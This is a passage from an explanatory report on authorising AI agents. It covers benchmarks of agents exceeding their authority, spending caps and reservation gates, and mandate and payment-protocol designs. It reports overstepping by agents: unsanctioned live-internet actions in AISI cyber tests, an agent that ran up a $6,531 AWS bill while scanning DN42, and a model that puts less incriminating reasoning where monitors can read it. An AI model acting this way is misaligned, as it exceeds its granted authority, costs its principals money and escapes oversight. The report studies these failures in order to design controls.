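| Cao and colleagues | A listed tool call outside the boundary, including unneeded access to data | Every task contains a tempting shortcut, which two test models tried out | 2.9% to 60.5% |
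| Qu and colleagues, first benchmark | An unauthorised change, or a read of sensitive material | Every task contains a trap that a careless agent would trigger and a cautious one would not | 0.2% to 27.7% |
| Qu and colleagues, follow-up | The same, plus any unrequested new or deleted file | More runs go to the kinds of task that most often cause overstepping | 4.8% to 57.2% |

The Authorization Drift Benchmark gives some idea of how much task selection can matter. Cao and colleagues accepted a task automatically only if the agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. The first drafts averaged about one in eight, and fewer than a quarter of them met the requirement. An AI reviewer then revised the drafts that fell short, often to make the temptation stronger, and the next round averaged two in eight. This is a sensible way to build what the researchers call a stress test, but it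 means that the way they selected and revised tasks partly determined the drift rate.

Because AuthorizationBench and the Authorization Drift Benchmark count different actions as violations, it is also hard to say which found the more serious problem. The Authorization Drift Benchmark's higher rates come from mostly older and smaller models, and from a definition that can treat reading one extra customer record as a violation. AuthorizationBench tests newer models and uses a narrower definition, which misses any unauthorised action its designers didn't list. Unauthorised actions in its 118 tasks with malicious instructions would not count as drift under the other benchmark's definition.

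Everyday rates could be lower, because most ordinary tasks probably contain no tempting shortcut, but they could be higher for long tasks. AuthorizationBench stops a run after five minutes or 35 turns, which leaves an agent little time to lose an instruction from memory or drift from the original task through a series of small changes. In all four benchmarks, the agent works from a request, not from a plan that the user has reviewed and approved. An approved plan might make the limits clearer, or it might make the agent more likely to proceed without asking. None of these studies tested this.

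### What developers and institutes reported

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its programming agent, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than those in the four benchmarks. However, the result compares the two models without giving a rate for either, and it covers more than acting out of scope.

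There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. According to the same document, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended on that reasoning, Astra would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

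However, in an outside test reported on 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulated cyber operations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be correct, because a model might overstep less across thousands of ordinary programming tasks but more in a specialised area where its greater ability gives it more ways to do so. If so, a principal would need to know the rate for the kind of work they are delegating, since an average over all tasks could be badly misleading.

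AISI has also seen agents exceed their authorisation outside a simulation. On 28 July it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that neither company sells. The 10 runs are about 8% of the total, but that figure combines several models on a single task, so it isn't a rate for any one of them. AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution.

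## What does a spending limit bound, and what does it leave open?

Agents sometimes overstep, so a principal will want at least one limit that holds no matter what the agent does. A spending limit is the obvious candidate.

### What a hard cap guarantees

Call the limit B. A hard cap sends every charge through a single enforcement point, or gate. When the agent wants to buy something, the gate approves the purchase only if

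spent so far + price ≤ B

and then adds the price to the amount spent. That amount starts at zero and no approval can take it above B, so total charged spending stays at or below B. Nothing in this argument depends on the agent. It could be careless, confused or trying hard to spend more, and the cap would still hold.

The argument holds only if every charge goes through the gate, each price is known in advance, and the gate handles requests one at a time. Real systems often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

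A limit on average cost is much weaker. It is the standard kind of limit in constrained Markov decision processes, the subject of a 1999 textbook by Eitan Altman. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. The constrained version also gives each action a cost. The agent then looks for the way of acting that earns the most on average, subject to

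E[C] ≤ d

where C is the total cost of a run, E[C] is its average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, and d is the limit.

Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of costing nothing and a 1% chance of costing $100,000. Its average cost is $1,000, so it meets a $1,000 limit on average cost. A hard cap of $1,000 would block the $100,000 charge. A firm that ran 100 such plans under the average limit alone would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one $100,000 bill.

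A limit on average spending makes sense for a company that runs thousands of small tasks, because the cheap ones offset the expensive ones. It suits a single approval badly, because the principal gets one outcome rather than the average. Someone also has to estimate the probabilities, and if they overlook a rare, expensive outcome, the plan will look cheaper than it is. The firm in the survey example surely meant its $2,000 as a hard cap.

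### Ten workers and one balance

Suppose ten workers (copies of an agent, or subagents) share a budget with $100 left. Each one checks the balance, sees $100 and starts an $80 call to a paid service. Every worker has followed the rule, but together they spend $800, because all ten checked the balance before any of the calls was deducted from it.

The remedy is to reserve money before the call and settle afterwards:

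1. The worker asks the gate to set aside the most that the call could cost. The gate checks the balance and reduces it in one step that no other request can interrupt.
2. If too little is left, the gate refuses and the call does not happen.
3. When the call ends, the gate records the actual charge and releases the rest of the reservation.

The gate's test becomes

spent + reserved + maximum price of this call ≤ B

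The first worker reserves $80, which leaves $20, and the gate refuses the other nine. If the call costs $55, the gate releases $25 and the balance is $45.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested spending caps on agents that handed work to several subagents at once. All 30 runs with an ordinary shared counter went over the cap, but none of the 30 runs with a counter that locked during each update did.

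Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. In a wider set of 110 entries, which adds feature requests and gaps that developers had acknowledged, Khan attributes more entries to agents that kept retrying (27) than to agents that handed out work in parallel (11). A second person who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately with the first. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the collection shows that overruns recur across projects but is weak evidence of how often they happen.

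Reservation ties up more of the budget than the calls spend, because the gate must set aside the maximum and most calls cost far less. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. If ten workers each make a $2 call and the gate sets aside $10 for each, they tie up a $100 budget to spend $20. A more exact way of counting tokens beforehand almost eliminates the excess but adds one or two seconds to each call.

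Sometimes the gate has no reliable maximum cost to reserve for a call. Reasoning models generate hidden text before they answer, and Khan reports that providers bill for this text even though the usual cap on output length does not cover it. A call can then cost more than the gate reserved. A gate can instead check total spending after each call, as in the case of the ten-cent cap that ended at twelve cents. If the agent makes one call at a time, the overshoot is less than the price of one call, but ten simultaneous calls could overshoot by almost the price of ten.

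### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

A gate can also release a reservation too early. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in which a principal authorises two payments, and the coordinating agent assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A requests its payment, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator eventually assumes that A has failed and makes A's payment available again, and B uses it. Then A's original payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments on an authorisation for two, although each decision looked reasonable at the time.

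Zhu and Wang's answer is that a timeout is not evidence that nothing happened. Once a request might have gone out, the money for it goes into quarantine. It leaves quarantine only when there is authenticated proof that the payment succeeded or failed, or when the system writes the money off. At every moment, the books have to satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

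where "committed" money has paid for something and "forfeited" money is what the system has written off. In the example, A's payment would have stayed in quarantine, and B would have had nothing left to spend.

This protection can leave some money unused, perhaps permanently. Money can also go unused when two branches of a task lose contact with each other. Neither can check whether the other has spent the last dollar, so they cannot both be free to spend it. The coordinator has to divide the money in advance, and one branch may then run out while the other has more than it needs. Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol stays within the limit, assuming, among other things, that every payment goes through the gate. They tested it by deliberately causing crashes in a small, non-commercial system.

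### Dividing a budget among subagents

When an agent delegates parts of a task, its subagents' budgets must add up to no more than its own. This is easy to get wrong. If an agent with $100 tells three subagents that the budget is $100, and each subagent has a separate counter for its own spending, they can spend $300 in total without any counter going over $100.

When a parent agent gives a subagent a spending allowance, it must therefore give up that amount from its own. Most permissions can be shared without the parent losing anything, as when an agent lets five subagents read the same file. But if an agent with $50 left let five subagents each spend $50, they could spend $250 in total.

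Even software built to divide a budget among agents can get the subtraction wrong. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a programming library that subtracts a subagent's allowance from the parent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 could give a subagent −$50 and end up with $150. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version. Khan's stricter approach uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that tries to use an allowance after handing it over. For a single agent, this kept to the cap no better than a four-line counter, but it helps when a programmer forgets the lock that prevents simultaneous changes to the budget.

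### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, published in January, put budgets of this kind into a broader agreement. A contract has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

- **I** is the input: what the agent receives, and in what form.
- **O** is the output the agent must produce, with a minimum quality.
- **S** is the set of skills, including tools, that the agent may use.
- **R** is the set of resource limits, such as tokens, web searches or dollars.
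- **T** is the start time and the duration.
- **Φ** is the set of success criteria, each with a weight.
- **Ψ** is the set of conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded. Reaching any one resource limit is enough.

If the firm in the survey example had written such a contract, S would have mattered more than R. An S that listed only buying panel responses, analysing them and writing a report would have excluded the emails, however little they cost.

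Ye and Tan's conservation rule covers every resource r separately. If agent j consumes c_j^(r) and the total budget is B^(r), then

Σ_j c_j^(r) ≤ B^(r)

The coordinating agent gives out allocations that add up to no more than the total budget. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for unexpected costs and returning unused amounts to a common pool. They tested contracts in four experiments, using two of Google's older and cheaper models.

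| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 70 programming problems, each tried with a contract (50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision) and without one (no token limit, at most six rounds) | 90% fewer tokens with a contract; 37 problems solved, against 42 without |
| Research reports | Three agents working in sequence on 50 topics, with and without allocated budgets | Allocations never exceeded the total; quality varied less |
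| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles under three contracts with different reasoning effort and time limits | 70%, 76% and 86% solved, rising with effort and time |
| Crisis messages | 24 scenarios, with and without a quality threshold and a limit on rounds | 23% fewer tokens; no significant difference in quality |

The token limit cannot have produced the 90% saving. Agents with a contract used 3,461 tokens on average, and the variance that Ye and Tan report is too small for even one of the 70 runs to have reached the limit of 50,000. The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds, from telling the agents how much budget they had left, or from both. The experiment changed these together, so it cannot separate their effects. The agents with contracts also solved five fewer problems. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop in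 performance.

In the research experiment, Ye and Tan report zero violations of the conservation rule, but also that one agent used 56,000 tokens of a 40,000-token budget before the monitor stopped it. The zero refers only to the allocations, which always added up correctly, and this does not guarantee that total consumption stays within the limit. If the other agents had used their full budgets, the extra 16,000 tokens could have taken the whole group over. Ye and Tan acknowledge that the overrun happened because their monitor counts a call's tokens only after the call has finished. One disastrous run without a contract also accounts for much of the steadier quality under contracts. The variance in quality is 26.7 times lower under contracts when that run is included, and 1.4 times lower when it is excluded.

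The puzzle experiment partly tests deadlines. Under the tightest contract, 26% of attempts ran out of time, which would account for most of the 30% that failed.

These experiments are decent evidence that limiting rounds and reminding agents of their budget makes them cheaper to run and more predictable. They provide little evidence about whether a hard token limit works under strain, since the one clear case of strain ended 40% over budget.

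### Do agents notice that they are running out?

An agent that foresaw that it would reach its spending limit could warn its principal, or drop a hopeless task before spending the rest of its budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, searching for answers to questions, fixing software bugs and managing a warehouse.

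The researchers let each agent work without a limit and recorded what it did. They then replayed the recording to the same model and asked at each turn how much more budget the task would need. The model either gave a range or declared the task impossible. For example, if a run went on to use another 600 tokens, a range of 500 to 800 would count as a hit and 300 to 500 would be too optimistic.

All five models were too optimistic on all four tasks, and models weaker at a task tended to be more optimistic about it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

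Task success was a poor guide to budget awareness. On the search task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its ranges contained the true figure less often (23.1% against 36.5%). Lin and colleagues report a weak correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, but the exact number is not very reliable. In the paper's introduction, it is the correlation between task success and how often the ranges were right, while in a later section it is the correlation between task success and predicting whether the task was feasible. It is also based on at most 15 pairings of model and task, because the warehouse task has no success rate. With 15 pairings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

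The warnings are still useful. Stopping each run at the model's first warning that the task was impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% in judging whether the box puzzle was still solvable. Its cost estimates improved less, and even after the full training, more than half of its ranges did not contain the true figure.

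The agents were not working under a cap when they made these estimates, so the study does not show how they would behave as real money ran out. But if they are equally optimistic then, a principal will usually hear about the problem late. Suppose the survey agent reports, with $1,900 of its $2,000 gone, that it needs another $600. The firm can still refuse, but then it may get very little for the $1,900. It would have had a much freer choice at $500. (An agent might also have reasons of its own to want a higher limit, which is a separate problem.)

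### The DN42 network scan

In May 2026, an AI agent tried to scan DN42, a hobbyist network where people practise running the technology that links the internet's large networks together. Neither the agent nor its cloud provider raised the alarm about the bill in time. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a first-hand account of the agent's dealings with the network. Lan Tian, a network engineer and DN42 participant, reproduces the participants' chat logs but did not operate the agent, so the details of the bill are second-hand.

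On 9 May the agent posted a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. Its user had asked it to join the network and index it, with a deadline the following week, when the agent's access key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, would expire. The agent asked an administrator to do the registration because its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories.

The operator's set-up restricted what the agent could write, but apparently not what it could spend. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the AWS key let the agent rent anything. The agent decided to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of failures, and rented five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly and created duplicates of the whole arrangement.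 The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42's members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

A budget alert would probably not have helped much. AWS's budget tool uses billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so it would have reacted at about the time the operator found out anyway. There was no gate, in the sense used above, to stop the charges beforehand. An alert on new servers, whose start AWS records within minutes, or a block on large ones would have worked much better here than a limit in dollars.

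Outsiders may have added to the bill. Lan Tian's post has a section on wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic, which the operator paid for. Strangers who deal with an agent can run down its budget. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", according to chat logs from Lan Tian that InfoQ cites. A better agent would probably have rented a smaller server, but a spending cap would have limited the loss with either agent.

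Even a strict cap would have protected DN42's members only by accident, because its purpose is to protect the operator. Most members run their part of the network on small rented servers, and a scan at 20 gigabits per second could have swamped them. DN42 does tolerate scans. According to Lan Tian's post, people who want to run one usually announce it on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. A cap of $5 would have helped the members, since a cheap server sends less traffic, but it would not have made the agent announce the scan or let anyone opt out.

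### Effects that never reach the budget

A budget limits an agent's impact only to the extent that the impact costs money and the cost is charged to that budget. That still rules out a lot. With $2,000, the survey agent cannot hire a call centre or buy nationwide advertising. A token limit will also eventually stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. But an agent can do a lot of harm without coming close to either limit.

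Many consequential actions cost almost nothing. The survey agent's 40,000 emails are one example, and a token limit would not have prevented them, since a single call to an email tool can reach one person or everyone on a list. In an experiment by Sikaroudi, no dollar limit could have separated an agent that broke a rule from one that followed it. Simulated airline customers pressed an agent to change their bookings without the clear "yes" that the airline's policy required. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the ordinary agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks. A version that could not use the booking tools until the customer said yes made none. The 50 tasks cost $3.13 with the ordinary agent and $3.47 with the restricted one, or six to seven cents a task. With another model, the agent that broke the rule was slightly more expensive.

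Agents can also use things that somebody has already paid for. The survey agent can use the firm's email account, customer list and employees' time at no extra charge. If it asks two analysts to spend a week checking responses, the firm loses two weeks of work, but the agent's spending does not increase.

If the limit is a prepaid balance, it rises whenever the agent earns money. Suppose the firm approves $2,000 and the survey agent sells its findings to another company for $3,000. The agent can then spend $5,000 in total. A limit on total spending would stay at $2,000, so the firm needs to specify which kind of limit it is approving.

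A wallet's balance can also grow while the principal loses money. An operator in Poland describes such a case on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects. In August the operator gave an agent a wallet with 21.5 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit, and told it to pay for itself. After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC. But the operator estimates that the agent's server cost about $10 a day, or roughly $300 over the month, and none of that came out of the wallet. Sikaroudi's library can miss costs too. It counts tokens and tool calls automatically but has no prices for them, so it counts dollars only if the developer's application reports them.

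Borrowing moves the cost into the future. An agent that orders on 30 days' credit has spent nothing yet. In Lin and colleagues' warehouse task, drawing credit gives the agent more cash now and repayments later. Promises also delay the cost. Suppose the survey agent offers a $10 voucher, valid from the following month, to every past customer who replies. The budget shows no charge when the emails go out, and the ten days end before anybody redeems a voucher. If 400 people reply, the firm owes $4,000.

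The reservation rule would catch this if the gate applied it to commitments as well as payments. The offer could cost up to 40,000 × $10 = $400,000, so with $1,640 left the gate would block it. A fixed-term subscription is just as easy to handle, because the gate can deduct the price of the whole term from the budget when the agent signs up. Liabilities with no known maximum, such as a lawsuit from somebody who had asked the firm never to write again, are much harder because the gate has no definite amount to reserve.

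Burdens on other people are the least likely to count against the budget, because the principal never gets a bill for them. DN42's members would have borne the load of the scan, and 40,000 people would have had to open or delete an unsolicited email. The principal may care about these people, but a budget in dollars does not reflect that.

One response is to budget for things other than money. Zhu and Wang let a budget set separate limits on several things, including how many times an agent may take a certain kind of action or disclose information to a particular recipient. In one of their examples, an agent may make at most 20 changes to a live system. The firm could likewise have capped the number of people contacted at 500. That would have ruled out the mass email, provided that some gate counted recipients rather than calls to the email tool.

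Counting treats every unit as equal, though. Twenty changes to a live system could be twenty corrected spellings or twenty deleted databases. The firm could try charging more against the budget for riskier actions, say $5 for each past customer the agent contacts. The mass email would then cost $200,000, and the gate would refuse it. But the budget would still let the agent write to 328 people, some of whom may have asked the firm never to contact them. The firm doesn't want those emails sent at all, so it has to forbid them separately.

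## How can an approval be written so that later plans can be checked against it?

The firm in the survey example can easily forbid the mass email once somebody has thought of it, but an approval that also works for unforeseen plans is much harder to write.

An approval that only lists steps stops covering the work as soon as the agent changes them. Approving only a purpose can justify almost anything. For example, "find out why customers cancel" could cover reading the support team's private messages or asking a competitor what its new customers complain about.

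An approval works better if it states effects and conditions that still make sense when the steps change. Someone who has never seen the original plan should be able to compare a new plan with the approval and tell whether the agent may go ahead, must ask first or must not proceed.

### A mandate for the survey

The firm could write its mandate under eleven headings.

| Field | The firm's wording |
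|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out why past customers cancelled, and report to the head of customer service. |
| Permitted effects | Buy survey responses, analyse them and write an internal report. |
| Forbidden effects | Do not contact anyone who has not signed up to answer surveys. Do not identify individual respondents. Do not publish anything. |
| Counterparties | Any survey panel on the firm's list of suppliers. |
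| Data | Survey answers, and cancellation records without names or contact details. |
| Budget | $2,000 in total, counting anything promised for later. Question no more than 500 people. |
| Duration | Ten days from approval. |
| Delegation | Subagents may analyse responses but not buy them. All of these terms apply to them too. |
| Premises | Panel members have agreed to answer surveys. The firm still needs the report for its pricing review. |
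| Triggers | Ask before reporting on fewer than 300 responses, before doing anything these terms do not cover, and whenever a premise turns out to be false. |
| When stuck | Stop spending, save the work and tell the firm what is missing. If nobody replies, wait. |

Ye and Tan's contracts, described in the previous section, cover skills, resources and time, but have no separate place for forbidden effects or premises. Tomašev and colleagues would add how often the agent must report its progress. They would also have the principal delegate only work whose result somebody can check, breaking a task into smaller parts until that is possible. The number of responses and their sources, for example, are easier to check than whether the agent has found the true reasons for cancelling.

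The premises leave out the original plan's assumption that the first panel could supply 500 suitable people. This assumption was about how to do the work, and the firm's consent did not depend on it. If it had been a premise, the agent would have had to ask the firm as soon as the panel ran short, even if another panel could do the job just as well.

### Three revised plans

Suppose the first panel has supplied its 120 responses for $360, and the agent proposes to buy the other 380 from a second panel, also at $3 each. That costs $1,140 and brings the total to $1,500. The people on the second panel have signed up to answer surveys, and the number questioned comes to 500. If the second panel is on the supplier list, the agent can go ahead without asking. Otherwise the terms do not cover the purchase, and the agent has to ask.

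The agent could instead stop at 120 responses and write its report. This is cheap, bothers nobody and breaks none of the prohibitions, but the agent still has to ask, because 120 is below the threshold of 300. A smaller sample tells the firm less. If 60% of respondents blame the price, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way with 120 responses and about 4 with 500, even if the respondents are a random sample. The firm may accept that to save $1,140, but the decision is the firm's. (The next section discusses how to set such thresholds.)

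The mass email fails the check because it contacts people who have not signed up to answer surveys, uses contact details that the agent may not use, and goes to 40,000 people when the limit is 500. The overlap between these limits is useful because even if the firm had forgotten to forbid contacting these people, the agent would still have had no permission to use their email addresses.

The mass email is an easy test, though, because a firm that already knows about it can write a mandate that rules it out. A fairer test is a plan the firm did not foresee, such as the agent posting its questions on a public forum where former customers talk to each other. The post is not among the permitted effects, because the agent would not be buying responses, but it is debatable whether the post "contacts" anyone. The agent has to ask anyway, because the firm required it to ask about anything outside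 the terms.

### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal definition of this kind of mandate. They call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking a delegation envelope:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

A is the set of actions available to the agent, and an action a belongs to the envelope only if it passes all four tests:

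- **σ (meaning):** it fits the task as specified.
- **ε (evidence):** it rests on sources that the agent may use and that are recent enough.
- **π (procedure):** it follows a permitted method.
- **ι (institution):** it is within the authority that the organisation has granted.

The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and either refers anything outside it to someone with authority or does nothing. This rule is stricter than the envelope reading in the first section, which tested only money and time.

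The main example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the new flight is domestic, is in the same cabin class and costs at most $200 more. It must work from the current travel policy and from airline listings less than 15 minutes old. Within these terms, it can hold a fare and draft a notification.

The example also shows how easily a written rule can miss a case. One line gives the conditions for acting alone, and another requires the agent to escalate if the flight is international, costs over $200 more or carries a visa risk. A cheap domestic flight in a different cabin falls under neither line. A third line happens to cover it by requiring the same cabin "unless approved".

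The formula also makes no provision for borderline cases, since an action either passes all four tests or does not. Armesto and Kolb describe the agent asking about a fare increase close to the cap, but an increase of $195 meets the written condition. An employer who wants the agent to ask at $195 has to write down a second, lower threshold for asking.

A second version of the definition covers tests whose results are uncertain. It permits an action only if the probability of passing all four tests is high enough, and more severe actions require a higher probability. That seems sensible, but if the agent estimates the probability itself, overconfidence will lead it to permit itself more actions.

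The check also has to cover the whole sequence of actions, because actions that are allowed individually may be forbidden together. For example, an organisation may let an employee draft a payment instruction or approve a payment, but forbid the same person to do both in one piece of work. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence. The survey mandate needs such a condition too, because the agent could identify a respondent by combining several harmless questions.

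The paper reports no experiments, and both authors are executives of a company that develops related products. Its definitions are useful for finding gaps in a mandate, but it provides no evidence that agents with such mandates overstep less.

### One approval in a working laboratory

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent this kind of mandate over a real laboratory instrument. They wanted to know which of six oxidants, and how much of it, produced the most of a particular dye compound. Chemists prepared a plate with 28 wells, 24 for different reaction mixtures and four for controls. The instrument analyses a sample from one well at a time, and each analysis counts as one injection.

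The agent drafted the limits from the researcher's requirements. These limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume of each injection, the allowed wells and a maximum of 20 injections. The researcher approved them once and, in a separate step, enabled the agent to act. The agent needed no further sign-off, and software checked each request to use the instrument against the approved limits.

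The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It also flagged two wells where the sample had probably failed to transfer. It ranked potassium permanganate far ahead of the other oxidants, and a separate analysis of the same measurements gave the same result.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace. The software refused or deferred 12 requests, all in the first 52 minutes.

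| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's power to act | 1 |
| The agent tried to start a second campaign on the same experiment | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Only three of these refusals were about authority. One stopped the agent from acting before it had permission, and two stopped it from creating a second set of limits, which might have come with a second budget. The other nine were for duplicate requests or a busy instrument. None of the twelve involved an unapproved well or method, or an injection over the limit. The agent kept to its mandate, so the campaign hardly tested whether the software would have stopped an agent that exceeded it.

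The agent also made fewer decisions than the original approval allowed. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked it to measure every well, which left it to choose only the order and which wells to repeat. Liu and colleagues tested its choices separately in 23 simulated campaigns on the stored results, with limits of between 1 and 28 injections. The agent identified the best well in every campaign that allowed eight or more injections, typically reaching it at around the seventh. But in the one campaign with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it went through the wells in order and reached the best one at its 21st. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a generous budget can change how an agent plans.

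A mandate is unusually easy to apply to a laboratory plate because every well has a label, software can count injections, and the work affected no outsiders. The checks also covered only the use of the instrument, so they would not have detected a dangerous experiment within the approved limits.

### Changing the approval

When the researcher asked for every well, the injection limit also rose from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the campaign record, outside the approval workflow. The campaign used 20 injections and did not need the higher limit.

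The researcher wanted the change, so the agent almost certainly had permission. But the software enforces whatever number is in the record, and a mistaken or unauthorised change could have entered it the same way. Someone who looked only at the number afterwards could not tell who had approved it. The case also shows that a principal may need to amend an approval soon after giving it. If the approval system doesn't allow amendments, people will probably work around it.

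The principal should therefore decide in advance who can change the mandate and how. It makes sense to make a mandate easier to narrow than to widen. Dakota, which sells payment software, lets only a recognised signer amend a payment mandate. The signer can always remove a payee, but can add one only if the mandate has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments. Without a ceiling, each new payee would have its own budget, and the agent could spend more in total without anyone approving a larger amount. Swapping one payee for another counts as adding one.

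Armesto and Kolb prove a similar point about envelopes. A revision cannot permit anything new if it makes every test at least as strict and leaves the available actions unchanged. A revision that gives the agent a new tool could permit something new, even if every test gets stricter.

### Payment mandates

In the laboratory, the same organisation ran the agent, the checks and the instrument, but when an agent buys something, the shop and the payment companies usually don't know what the user told it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches a signed record of the user's approval to the purchase. AP2's *Agent Authorization* argues that even well-behaved agents need tighter limits than human users because they are less predictable.

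Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the final basket and price and signs for exactly that. A user who will be away signs an "open" mandate containing conditions, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase. The shop checks the purchase against the conditions on merchants and items, and the payment companies check it against the conditions on payment. Ordinary code, not a language model, must make these checks and display the screen on which the user approves the mandate.

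The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a list of allowed payees, ranges for the amount and date, and a hard cap on total repeated payments. An open mandate also names the agent's cryptographic key, so that another agent cannot use the mandate. The firm in the survey example could use AP2 to let the agent pay only approved panels and spend no more than $2,000. AP2 would not restrict the emails, because no shop or payment company has to approve them.

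In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, a commentary published in August, Luitel (2026) describes how an agent can be authorised to do more than its user asks. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. Many websites let an application act for a user with an access token, a digital pass that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The token still works at the checkout, and the retailer never sees the instruction not to buy, so the earlier approval overrides the current instruction. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference that appears in every company's records, and checking the task's own limits before each action.

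This criticism is about access tokens, not AP2's mandates, although the headline names Google. Luitel accepts that AP2 meets some requirements for better evidence, but objects that it does not specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep records. The specification does leave record-keeping out of its scope. On losses, *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says only that AP2 will provide evidence that would help payment networks work out who is liable.

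AP2 answers part of the criticism. An agent instructed only to search would have no signed mandate to buy the shirt, so a shop that required one would refuse the order. But a signed mandate can remain valid after the user no longer wants the purchase. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and a sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour. In another of its examples, a user wants to buy a pair of shoes as soon as the price drops below $100, which could take weeks. If the user changes their mind after three days and tells only the agent, the shop would still see a valid mandate.

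### What the wording cannot settle

Some of what people want is hard to turn into conditions that software can check. In an example from the AP2 documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to check, but AP2's standard conditions for a basket cover only which merchants and which items are acceptable, so somebody has to turn "close" into a list of seats. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy and get the user's approval. A shop that is unsure can also bring the user back to confirm. "Close" is still vague, but the user can see how the agent has interpreted it. Armesto and Kolb likewise say that their method moves ambiguity to where people can inspect it, without removing it.

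A limit can be unclear even when it is written as a number. The AP2 documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example of a maximum is 100.50, which would be about one dollar if read as cents.

No mandate can list everything, so the principal also has to decide whether the agent may take unlisted actions without asking. If it may take none, the survey agent needs permission even to read public reviews of the firm, which is free and harmless. But if all unlisted actions are allowed, the firm has to foresee every harmful plan. A reasonable compromise is to allow unlisted actions that only read public information or are easy to undo, and to require permission for any that spend money, contact people or delete anything. The survey mandate is stricter than this, so the agent would ask some pointless questions.

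The agent may also ask for permission and get no reply. Under the survey mandate, it must then wait, which could use up the ten days if the only person who can answer is on holiday. But if no reply counted as consent, an agent could get permission for almost anything by asking when nobody was there to refuse.

A plan can also pass every test and still contain something the principal would want to know about. Suppose the second panel is on the supplier list, charges $3 a response, and announced yesterday that hackers had stolen its members' answers. The mandate allows the agent to buy from the panel without asking, but a sensible employee would check with the firm first. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is technically acceptable but doubtful enough to question, and they want contracts to allow renegotiation after unforeseen events. When the agent is a person, the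 law has rules for filling such gaps, which a later section covers. The firm could tell the agent to ask whenever something seems wrong, but it would then depend on the agent to recognise that the theft matters.

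## How much freedom to change the plan should an approval leave?

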